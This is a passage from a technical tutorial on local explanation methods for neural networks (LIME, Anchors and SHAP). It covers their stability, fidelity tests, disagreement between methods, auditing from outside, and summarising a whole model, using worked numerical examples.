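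3. Skip the explanation method and query the network directly. Make the same set of changes to both inputs and compare the effects on the output. If the effects differ, the network treats the inputs differently for changes of that size.

The first check removes most of the noise. For the wide fit above, using the same 5,000 random changes at both inputs reduces the noise in the difference from about 0.012 to 0.0002, so the real difference of 0.011 becomes easy to see. Patel used the same random changes when comparing explanations before and after grouping people's ages. But the noise floor in that study came from runs with different seeds, so it overstates the noise in a comparison that uses the same seed, and a change smaller than the floor may still be real.

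All three checks are necessary because more than one cause can be present. With bins, both a bend and a bin edge lie between the inputs (0.50, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.51). Adding 0.005 to A at each input shows that the network treats the two inputs differently. Moving the bin edge would still make LIME's explanations identical, which might suggest that the network treats them alike.

The third check should use changes of the size that the explanation is meant to cover. Changes of 0.005 reveal the bend here, but changes of 0.5 would produce nearly the same range of effects at both inputs. Confirming that the predicted class stayed the same is also not enough. In Patel's experiment, 45 to 94 per cent of people, depending on how the ages were grouped, had a large change in a SHAP attribution but no change in predicted class.

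For an anchor, a user can check whether the neighbour meets the rule. The rule has the same precision for both inputs if the neighbour meets it, gets the same prediction and has the same perturbation distribution. The search might return a different rule for the neighbour, but this would not make either rule wrong. For text and photographs, the perturbation distribution depends on the original input, so the user has to estimate the precision again for the neighbour.

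### Smooth networks and stable explanations

If a network's output changes slowly with its input, its exact SHAP values must too. Khan and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for exceptions. They define a method's *astuteness* as the probability that two random inputs within distance r of each other have explanations that differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. A single neighbour with a very different explanation can determine the local Lipschitz estimate, but not astuteness.

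If a network has d features and its output changes by at most L per unit of input, exact SHAP values are fully astute with λ = 2√d · L, meaning that they change by at most λ per unit of input. For ReLU(A + B − 1), λ is 4, but SHAP's attributions for the two neighbours change by only 0.35 per unit. With 100 features, λ is 20 times L, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. The guarantee weakens if L holds only for most pairs of inputs, and it can weaken further because SHAP also runs the network on inputs with features removed. It also doesn't cover the sampling noise in KernelSHAP.

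SHAP's attributions can change sharply between similar inputs when the model's output changes quickly. In the zigzag network, with the same background data as before, the attribution for x drops from 0.3 at x = 0.300 to −0.276 at x = 0.301. Both values are exact, and neither noise nor a bin edge causes the drop. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) reports something similar for a model of patients. Among one patient and their 50 nearest neighbours, the SHAP values for age were positive for some and negative for others, even at nearly the same age. If a doctor told that patient "your age raised the score", the reason would not apply to some very similar people.

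Slopes can be unstable even when the output changes slowly. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds the change in an explanation by the network's sensitivity times the explanation's sensitivity to the network's output. This bound does not help with the two neighbours, because their outputs differ by 0.01 while their slopes differ by 1. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that stability depends partly on the network's curvature and that some explanations change faster than the network's output.

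For LIME without bins, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the coefficients change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of input, where G is the network's steepest slope and σ is the standard deviation of the samples. In the two-neighbour example, the limit is about 354 for the narrow fit and 1.4 for the wide one. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, however, smaller values of σ gave stable explanations with fewer samples. The mismatch probably arises because the theorem ignores sampling noise. A narrow sample rarely includes a bend, so a linear model fits it closely and the coefficients contain less noise.

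### Whether an explanation should be stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two arguments for stability. An explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly the same nearby, and a user who wants to apply it to similar inputs needs it to hold there. When the network itself is unstable, they suggest that whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. An engineer tracing a fault needs to see every influence on the output, even one that disappears for slightly different inputs. Someone who wants to learn about the thing the network predicts, such as a disease, should look for influences that persist among similar inputs, and may reasonably want an explanation more stable than the network.

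Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that weaknesses in the network worsen an explanation method's score on the usual measures. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel led a network to misclassify about half the altered copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85 per cent. The copies looked like the original, but there was little reason to expect the same explanation. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare only inputs that are close together and have similar logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

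This correction is sensible for inputs on which the network's answer changes, but it does not fully separate the method's behaviour from the network's. The scores of 0 and 0.01 are similar, so the two neighbours would count as comparable, and a method that correctly reported their different slopes would still look unstable.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the strongest case against treating stability as a goal in itself. Their *max-sensitivity* measure is the largest change in the explanation within a given distance of the input. They do not divide by the distance between inputs, so the measure stays finite even when an explanation jumps. An explanation that never changes, such as "A 1, B 0" for every input and every network, gets the best possible score.

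They therefore pair it with a second measure, *infidelity*:

infidelity = E[(I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a random change to the input, and I · e(x) is the effect that the attributions predict, found by multiplying each feature's change by its attribution and adding up the results. The rest is the network's actual response, so infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction. Its value depends on how large the changes are. For the two neighbours, the infidelity is the same at both inputs:

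| Standard deviation of the changes | Narrow fit (0.002) | Wide fit (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Almost 0 | 0.000002 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

For small changes, the narrow fit is almost perfect, while the wide fit is wrong by about half the combined change in A and B. The wide fit's infidelity looks tiny here only because the changes are tiny. For large changes, the wide fit has half the infidelity of the narrow one, so there it is more faithful as well as more stable. Sarpong and Commey conclude from the work of Yeh and colleagues that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. They see the real tension as between fidelity at the input and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood, and the table supports this view.

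### What averaging costs

The right fix depends on why the explanations differ. If the cause is noise, a user can increase the number of queries or average several runs on the same input, which takes only more computation. If the cause is a bin edge, the user can turn off the bins or report how the explanation changes when the edge moves. If the network's own behavior changes between the inputs, a more stable explanation must omit some of that change.

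The usual way to make explanations of similar inputs more alike is to explain many nearby inputs and average the explanations. Yeh and colleagues proved that the averaged explanation is no more sensitive to small changes in the input than the original explanations are on average. They also gave conditions under which averaging lowers infidelity, mainly that the explanation varies much more than the network does. Agarwal and colleagues proved that averaging the network's slopes in this way is the same as fitting LIME to a wider sample, so it also loses detail near the input.

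Yeh and colleagues tested averaging on 50 images per dataset with three slope-based methods, which did not include LIME or SHAP. For plain slopes on handwritten digits, averaging reduced max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On photographs, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. However, they measured infidelity with large changes to the image, such as replacing a whole digit with a noisy blank image. The results therefore do not show that averaging improves fidelity for small changes, and the two-neighbour example suggests that it can reduce fidelity.

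Even for large changes, averaging over too wide an area makes explanations less faithful. As Yeh and colleagues widened the area, the explanations of the digits kept getting more stable, but infidelity first fell and then rose. Averaging also takes many more queries. They averaged over 200 nearby points, and doing the same for LIME, with 5,000 altered inputs per point, would take a million queries to explain one prediction.

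*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that another repair, MeTFA, slightly lowered the fidelity of some methods on the usual measures but greatly raised it on measures that allow for noise. The paper suggests that the original explanations had scored well partly by fitting artefacts. This may be right, but the same paper introduced the measures on which MeTFA did best. The 2021 comparison with white-box models gives another reason not to choose a method by stability alone, since LIME was the least stable method there but gave the most accurate explanations.

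Users who control the network can make it smoother instead. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* lists ways to stabilise explanations based on slopes, including penalising large weights, replacing ReLUs with smoother units, and penalising curvature. Yeh and colleagues tried *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. For a digit classifier trained this way, SHAP's max-sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 1.20 to 0.14. Both measures improved because there was less variation to explain. But these explanations describe a different network, so they don't help an applicant whom the original network has already refused.

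## Testing fidelity and dealing with methods that disagree

An explanation that stays the same for similar inputs can still be wrong about the network, so users also need to test its fidelity. Some tests need only a few extra queries, while others require the network's weights, newly trained models or a group of volunteers.

### Trying the explanation on fresh inputs

LIME fits its surrogate to a set of altered inputs, and a good fit on that set can be partly luck. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note that machine learning engineers normally hold back some data to check a fitted model, but say they know of no LIME implementation that does this.

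If a network's output has no linear relationship with its 20 yes/no features, a surrogate fitted to 25 altered inputs will still have an R² of about 0.83 on average, because it has 20 coefficients to adjust. On new altered inputs, it will predict less accurately than a constant would. A large sample doesn't always prevent this overfitting. At a kernel width of 1, 5,000 altered inputs with 20 features are equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones, so chance alone would produce an R² of about 0.2.

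To test a LIME explanation, the user generates new altered inputs the same way LIME did, queries the network, and calculates the surrogate's weighted R² on them without refitting it. For an anchor, the user draws new inputs that meet its rule and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Testing fit is less suitable for SHAP, because its surrogate can fit badly even when the Shapley values are exact. A poor fit shows only that the attributions do not predict the effects of changes to the input.

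Passing this test shows only that the explanation holds for inputs generated by that rule. In the earlier example, where few applicants with A also had B, the anchor "if A, then approve" would again have a precision of 0.99 on new altered inputs, although its precision on real applicants was only 0.55. Users who have real data should therefore test the explanation on that data too.

### Removing the top-ranked features

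If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should change the output a lot. A *deletion* test removes features in order of rank and records the output after each step. In this example, removing a feature means setting it to 0. The table shows the results for the applicant with A = B = C = 1.

| Order of removal | Score after one | After two | After three | Average drop |
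|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.37 |
| A, B, C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.23 |
| A, C, B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |

LIME produces the order in the first row with a kernel width of 2 and the order in the second with a width of 0.75. The second order is better after one removal and worse after two, so the result depends on how many features the test removes. The third order has the largest average drop, but it ranks C between A and B, so a method that gives A and B equal attributions cannot produce it. The test therefore penalises explanations for treating two identical features alike.

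*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compares the average drop with the average drop when the features are removed in reverse order. A positive difference counts as a pass. The order C, A, B passes with a difference of 0.13, while A, B, C fails with −0.13, even though A and B have the largest effects when removed alone.

Another version of the test correlates the attributions with the drops from removing each feature alone, which are 1, 1 and 0.7. With absent features set to 0, the SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and their correlation with the drops is −1. Computed against all eight applicants, the values are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.35, and the correlation is +1. Both sets are exact, so the difference in correlation comes from the choice of comparison and doesn't indicate an error in either set.

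Removal tests also query the network on inputs unlike its training data, because a removed feature has to be replaced with something, such as a zero, a grey patch or a value from another row. The network may not handle these inputs sensibly, so a change in output may come from the missing information or from the unusual input. For example, if the earlier network had an extra term, 10 × C × (1 − D), and D always equalled C in real applicants, the term would be zero for all of them. Setting D to 0 would still raise the score from 1.7 to 11.7, so the test would rank D as by far the most important feature.

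Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with "remove and retrain", which retrains the model without the top-ranked features. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) objects that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different network. If D always equals C, a network retrained without C can use D instead and lose no accuracy, so C would look unimportant even if the original network relied on it completely.

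### Randomising the weights

Someone with access to the weights can check whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and after each step produced a new *saliency map*, a picture showing which pixels mattered. Maps based on the network's slopes changed as the weights did. Maps from Guided BackProp, which modifies the slopes as they pass back through the layers, did not change.

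In a related check, researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for a handwritten zero, even though the network could do no better than chance. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that passing this check is a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method can respond to every weight and still rank the features wrongly. It can also be unclear whether a method has failed, because numerical measures sometimes detected a change between two maps that looked almost the same. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the result also depends on the task the network was trained for. On tasks they designed, Guided BackProp did as well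 as plain gradients. The time-series study *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) therefore advises against comparing methods by this check alone.

LIME, Anchors and SHAP depend on the network's weights only through its outputs, so they should pass the weight-randomization check almost automatically when the outputs change. For them, the check is mainly useful for catching software mistakes, such as loading an old copy of the network. Users should compare the numbers rather than the pictures, because LIME's patches follow the outlines of objects in the photograph and can make its explanation of a random network look reasonable.

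### Models whose reasons are known

A more direct test is to explain a model that people already understand, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in 2016 with classifiers limited to ten words. Han and colleagues propose *model recovery* as a criterion for such tests. If the black box is a linear model, the explanation method should return that model for at least one choice of neighbourhood.

For the linear model 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.7C, LIME and KernelSHAP both return exactly these weights when absent features are set to 0. Numerical columns are harder to test because the methods' outputs need not match the model's weights. For the earlier column that adds 3 points per unit, LIME's coefficient changed with the number of bins, and SHAP would attribute 6 points to a value two units above average.

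The 6 correctly gives the column's contribution compared with an average input, so it is wrong only if the tester is looking for the model's weight. A test that ranks features by their weights would therefore penalize SHAP for measuring contributions instead.

Passing a test on a simple model is also weak evidence that a method will be faithful to a complicated one, which may have no accurate linear surrogate. Krishna and colleagues point out that we usually don't know the true importance of features in the models people most need to explain.

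### Asking people to predict the model

The most expensive test measures whether people can use an explanation to predict the network's behaviour on other inputs. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. They gave LIME explanations to 24 participants and SHAP explanations to 22, all with a technical background and some data science experience. The researchers replaced the feature names with codes because people in a trial run had relied on what they knew about factors such as crime rates instead of reading the explanations.

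Each participant studied three explained predictions and then predicted the network's output for two other homes, both of which the network had misclassified. Afterwards they saw explanations of misclassified and contrasting examples and predicted the network's output for the same two homes again.

| Correct predictions of the network's output | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| After three explanations | 20 of 48 | 15 of 44 |
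| After the extra examples | 31 of 48 | 23 of 44 |

Random guessing among three classes would be right a third of the time, so the first set of explanations helped little, if at all. However, the network's mistakes were hard to predict, because a participant who correctly worked out the price would give the wrong answer about the network. Participants may have improved later partly because they saw the same homes twice. No group worked without explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations contributed.

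It did show that people can misjudge their own understanding. In an earlier task, 15 of the 20 participants interviewed said that the first of two homes was harder, often explaining that they had since learned to read the charts. None of the 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly.

A low score in such a test may be due to the explanation, the way the software displays it, or the reader. Jalali and colleagues found that SHAP's charts changed scale from one input to the next, so features with tiny attributions could have long bars. The numbers behind those bars might have been exact. As in the earlier study of anchors with students, the result describes how a method worked for a particular group of readers.

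### Auditing from outside

All the tests so far require at least the ability to query the network on chosen inputs. An applicant who distrusts a lender usually can't do this. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only the decisions and explanations that a random sample of people received. A group of applicants could collect this kind of data by pooling their letters.

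A local explanation can be treated as a region around the input together with a simple classifier for that region. For an anchor, the region contains every input that meets the rule, and the classifier always gives the same answer. The *local loss* is the share of real inputs in the region for which the classifier and the network disagree. An auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some limit, such as 10 per cent.

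To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants it covers. The anchor "if C, then approve" covers half of all applicants in the example, so a sample of 20 would contain about ten. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, finding ten others takes about ten million applicants. A much smaller sample will probably contain only the person who received the explanation. The lender could then invent almost any reason that matched that person's decision, and nothing in the sample would contradict it.

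Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining weak evidence from many regions cannot help in general. They construct classifiers for which an auditor with only a handful of points per region learns nothing about how many explanations are bad. Unless the sample size is at least roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of people covered by the smallest region, any auditor will misjudge some classifier and set of explanations at least a third of the time. This is a worst case, so some explanations may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a sample of that order, so auditing is practical when every region is large.

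The region that a local explanation covers can become tiny when the network has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres of nearly equal size, and the classifier gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere applies within some distance of that point. If the distance is large, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them, but if it is small, the region contains hardly any data. They prove that the explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion.

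Anchors for tables with few columns can have regions large enough to audit. For photographs, the regions contain mostly unrealistic composites and hardly any real pictures. SHAP does not fit the framework because its attributions do not come with a region or a classifier. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the decisions, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways.

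Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly argues that a single explanation tells its reader nothing about a model that could be complex, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation stays the same for nearby inputs. A lender's letter would then need to state how widely its reasons apply as well as what they are.

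### Checking explanations across several models

A developer can train several models on the same data and compare their explanations. Spieker and colleagues do this with *metamorphic testing*, a technique for software whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input and checks whether the outputs are related in the expected way.

They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine quality. A group of almost equally accurate models is called a *Rashomon set*. The table shows how often SHAP and LIME violated each expected relation.

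| Expected relation | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wines: SHAP | Wines: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
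| Changing a low-ranked feature barely changes the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in the same ratio as their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The 14 per cent in the second row is a share of the pairs of wine models that agreed on the top feature, not of all explanations. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that a violation doesn't always mean an explanation is wrong. The two zigzag networks in the discussion of SHAP have exact attributions but would violate this relation, because raising x moves their outputs in opposite directions. Exact SHAP values can also violate the fourth relation, because an important column gets an attribution of zero when its value is average.

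The violations do show that, on these data, a user who expected an attribution twice as large to mean twice the effect would often have been wrong. The rankings were more reliable. Their average correlation with the models' sensitivities was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data, compared with about zero for random attributions. No neural network was accurate enough for either set, so the rates describe only models built from decision trees.

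### How often methods disagree

Several explanations may pass these tests and still differ, which Krishna and colleagues called the *disagreement problem*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The sample was small and limited to people who use these tools at work, so these proportions may not apply more widely.

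The participants did not expect the numbers to match, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They counted it as disagreement when the methods named different top features (21 of the 25 participants), gave a top feature opposite signs (19) or ranked the top features in a different order (18). Sixteen also compared the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

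Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only those in the same position. The rankings C, A, B and A, B, C from the example network have a feature agreement of 0 for k = 1, one half for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, but their rank agreement is 0 for every k. A report that two methods "agree on the top features" therefore means little without k, especially when the model has few features.

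The researchers applied the measures to eight models on four datasets and six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP but not Anchors. They found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model and data. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

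### Why no method is best everywhere

Han and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by treating eight methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, as versions of one procedure that fits a linear model to the network over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether they try to match the network's outputs or its slopes. The table shows the results of five of them for the applicant with A = B = C = 1, with features allowed to take values between 0 and 1 where a method requires it.

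| Method | Changes that count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One feature switched off | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Plain gradients | Tiny changes | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| LIME, width 2 | Any features switched off, small changes counting more | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| KernelSHAP, zeros | Any features switched off, very small and very large changes counting most | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients | All features reduced together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

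The methods agree on C, whose effect is always the same, and disagree on A and B, whose effects depend on each other. For the linear model 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.7C, all five methods would return 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. So when the features are yes/no and the methods use the same zero reference, a disagreement larger than the sampling noise is a sign that the network isn't linear. Agreement doesn't prove that the network is linear, since KernelSHAP and integrated gradients agree here even though it isn't.

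Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a network isn't linear, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another. Its error there is at least as large as the maximum error, over all inputs, of the linear model that keeps that maximum smallest. For the eight applicants, that model is 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.7C − 0.25, which is off by 0.25 for every applicant. The slopes at the approved applicant give the linear model A + B + 0.7C − 1, which is exact when at least one of A and B holds but off by 1 when neither does.

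The proof is simple, because one can always choose a neighbourhood that contains an input where the explanation fails. That neighbourhood may consist of inputs nobody cares about, so the theorem does not mean that all explanations are equally good. It prevents any single method from being best for every purpose, but once the user has chosen a neighbourhood and a way to measure error, one linear explanation is the best for that choice.

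The account does not cover some methods, such as DeepLIFT, and Han and colleagues did not analyse rules such as anchors. They argue that LIME is not a true approximation when its surrogate takes yes/no inputs and the network takes numbers, as happens with LIME's default bins.

### Comparing LIME, Anchors and SHAP

Experiments comparing the three methods show no overall winner, which agrees with the theory. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 100 inputs from each of two medical datasets, using a neural network for heart disease and a random forest for thyroid cancer recurrence. *Effective complexity*, the number of features needed to alter the prediction, measures how short an explanation can be. Lower is better for all three measures.

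| Measure | Heart: Anchors | Heart: LIME | Heart: SHAP | Thyroid: Anchors | Thyroid: LIME | Thyroid: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Undefined | 0.30 | 0.36 | Undefined | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.76 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.97 |
| Effective complexity | 3.5 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Anchors needed the fewest features. LIME had lower infidelity than SHAP, but on the heart data the gap of 0.06 could easily be chance, because infidelity varied by about 0.4 from one input to another. LIME was the most stable method on the heart data but not on the thyroid data. Infidelity is undefined for anchors because they do not assign numbers to features, so the table cannot show whether anchors were more faithful. SHAP had the highest satisfaction ratings, but they came from a language model simulating people.

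An older benchmark shows how a shared measure can favor some methods over others. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) measured how often each explanation reproduced the model's decision. It tested three models on German credit data, none of them a neural network. LIME scored at least 0.98 for all three, SHAP between 0.67 and 0.91, and Anchors between 0.62 and 0.80.

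SHAP has no local surrogate of the usual kind, so Bodria and colleagues tested its fidelity by training an extra classifier on the sum of each input's SHAP values. But SHAP's local accuracy property guarantees that this sum, plus a constant, equals the model's output. Applying the model's own threshold should therefore reproduce nearly every decision, so the low fidelity scores probably reflect the extra classifier more than the attributions. In another test, they removed features and correlated the effects with the attributions. SHAP did better than LIME on the two boosted-tree models, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.43 against LIME's 0.16 and 0.34, but the results varied greatly between inputs.

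Anchors took between 2 and 35 seconds per explanation on the benchmark's two datasets, while LIME took at most 0.2 seconds. Bodria and colleagues set the minimum precision for Anchors to 0.40, far below the usual 0.95. If they used this setting throughout, it may help explain the anchors' low scores on the credit data.

### Different questions or a mistake

Two explanations can differ in every way the data scientists described and both be correct. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' interviews had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and considered this a clear contradiction. But the signs can differ because the methods make different comparisons. For the network ReLU(A + B − 1) at the input (0.90, 0.49), LIME with four bins gave B a coefficient of −0.125, while the slope with respect to B is 1. LIME compared B's bin with the others,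 most of which have higher values of B. The slope describes the effect of a small rise from the current value. Increasing B by 0.01 raises the score from 0.39 to 0.40, so someone who wants to know the effect of a small increase should use the slope.

An anchor can likewise consist only of C even when SHAP ranks C last. C guarantees approval, but it adds slightly less to the score than A or B when measured against all eight applicants.

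Other discrepancies are errors whichever question the method is meant to answer. They include SHAP values that do not add up to the required total, an anchor whose precision on fresh altered inputs is clearly below τ, and a LIME coefficient well above the noise for a column the network never uses. A surrogate with a low R² on fresh inputs is a less obvious case. Its coefficients may be the best available, but they do not describe the network well enough to settle a disagreement.

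When the cause is unclear, a user can take three steps:

1. Write down what each explanation compares, including the reference input or background data, the altered inputs and their weights.
2. Run the methods again with these choices matched as closely as possible. LIME with KernelSHAP's weights, the same altered inputs and a surrogate that is exact at both ends should return the Shapley values. If a difference larger than the noise remains, there is a mistake in the software or the settings.
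3. If the results now agree, choose the comparison that fits the decision at hand, and query the network directly where possible.

Averaging the conflicting explanations is a poor substitute. Occlusion gives A an attribution of 1 and SHAP gives it 0.5, but their average, 0.75, measures neither the effect of switching A off nor A's share of the score.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network itself so that different explanation methods agree more. This might make the network easier to explain, since the methods Han and colleagues describe agree when a model is linear. It does not help with a network already in use, and agreement does not prove fidelity. In Spieker and colleagues' experiment, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 wine models on almost every input, and the researchers could not tell whether the models really shared that top feature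 or LIME had hidden their differences. Someone can also design a biased model so that its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. If a lender's explanations all give a protected characteristic no weight, a reviewer should still change that characteristic for a range of real applicants and check whether any decision changes.

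## Building an account of the whole model

An explanation can pass every fidelity test and still describe only one prediction, but a lender deciding whether to approve a network needs to know what it does for all applicants. There are five main ways to build an account of the whole model. For a complicated network, none of them can produce an account that is short, complete and exact at once, and they differ in which of these qualities their accounts lack.

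| Route | What it covers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Select a few single explanations | The features or inputs that those explanations mention | Everything else the network does |
| Average many attributions | Every input in the sample | Direction, combinations of features, small groups |
| Fit a readable imitation | Every input, or every input that meets a rule | The cases where the imitation and the network differ |
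| Replace the network | Every input | The original network's behaviour, and perhaps some accuracy |
| Examine the internals | The computation on the inputs studied | Whatever the readable version of the network fails to reproduce |

### Selecting a few explanations

In the 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed *submodular pick*, which chooses a small set of explanations that together show as many important features as possible. The user decides how many explanations to read, and this number is the budget, B. The method then takes four steps:

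1. Run LIME on every input in a dataset and record the size of each coefficient, ignoring its sign.
2. For each feature, add up these sizes over all the inputs and take the square root. The result is the feature's importance, I.
3. Choose the explanation whose features have the largest total importance.
4. Keep adding the explanation that contributes the most importance from features not yet shown, until there are B explanations.

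The quantity that the method tries to maximise is the coverage of the chosen set V:

c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over every feature j that appears in at least one explanation in V

Finding the set of explanations with the highest coverage for a given budget is NP-hard. But coverage is *submodular*, meaning an explanation never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set. Adding the explanation that increases coverage most at each step is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest coverage possible with the same budget.

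Suppose there are six equally important features and a budget of two explanations. One explanation shows features 1, 2 and 3, another shows 4, 5 and 6, and a third shows 2, 3, 4 and 5. The method starts with the third because it shows the most features. Either of the others then adds only one new feature, so the chosen pair shows five features, although the first two explanations together would have shown all six.

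The guarantee concerns which features the user sees, not fidelity. In the example network, LIME's explanation of the applicant with A = B = C = 1 has nonzero coefficients for all three features, so it alone achieves full coverage. Yet it does not show that A and B affect the output only together, and its surrogate gets one of the eight applicants wrong. With a larger budget, the method would have no basis for choosing among further explanations, because none would add coverage.

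Submodular pick helped people in experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose between two versions of the classifier that separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, the original and one retrained without many of the misleading words. The retrained version did better on websites about the same subjects but was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6 per cent against 94.0), so anyone who relied on the held-out posts would have chosen the worse classifier.

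Each participant saw six explanations per classifier, with six words in each. Most participants identified the better classifier, and more did so when submodular pick chose the explanations than when they were chosen at random. In another experiment, participants marked words that the original classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the classifiers did much better on the websites, and the gain was again larger with submodular pick.

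This method easily picked out words such as "Posting" because they appeared in so many posts. It totals a feature's importance over all inputs, so a feature that strongly affects predictions for very few people gets a low score. A reviewer looking for unfair treatment of a small group could easily miss it in a set of inputs chosen this way. The method also has to explain every input before it can choose any, which takes five million queries for 1,000 inputs at 5,000 queries each.

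For anchors, the pick works with inputs instead of features, choosing the rules that together apply to as many cases in a validation set as possible. In the 2018 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on boosted trees that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. One anchor covered 4.8 per cent of test cases on average, while ten chosen anchors covered about 50 per cent. Ten anchors of average size could cover at most 48 per cent, even without overlap, so the chosen anchors must have been broader than average.

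That is a large improvement, but half of the cases still had no explanation, and the model was not a neural network. For the neural network trained on the same data, the average anchor covered only 1.1 per cent of cases, so ten anchors with average coverage could cover at most 11 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the results for their other models were similar but give no figures.

In the example network, the pick can recover the whole model:

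| Rule added | Applicants covered so far |
|---|---|
| If C, then approve | 4 of 8 |
| If neither B nor C, then refuse | 6 of 8 |
| If neither A nor C, then refuse | 7 of 8 |
| If A and B, then approve | 8 of 8 |

All four rules have a precision of 1, so together they give the right decision for everyone. But with a budget of one, the user would see a rule for approval and none for refusal. In *CFIRE*, a paper on building global rules from local explanations, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) observed the same problem in many trained networks, where a class may have no rule if the budget is too small.

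### Averaging attributions

SHAP users often summarise a model by explaining many inputs and averaging each feature's attributions. The table shows A's and B's SHAP values for the example network when the background data contain all eight applicants equally. C's value is 0.35 when C holds and −0.35 when it does not, regardless of A and B.

| A, B | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|
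| 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1, 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0, 1 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0, 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

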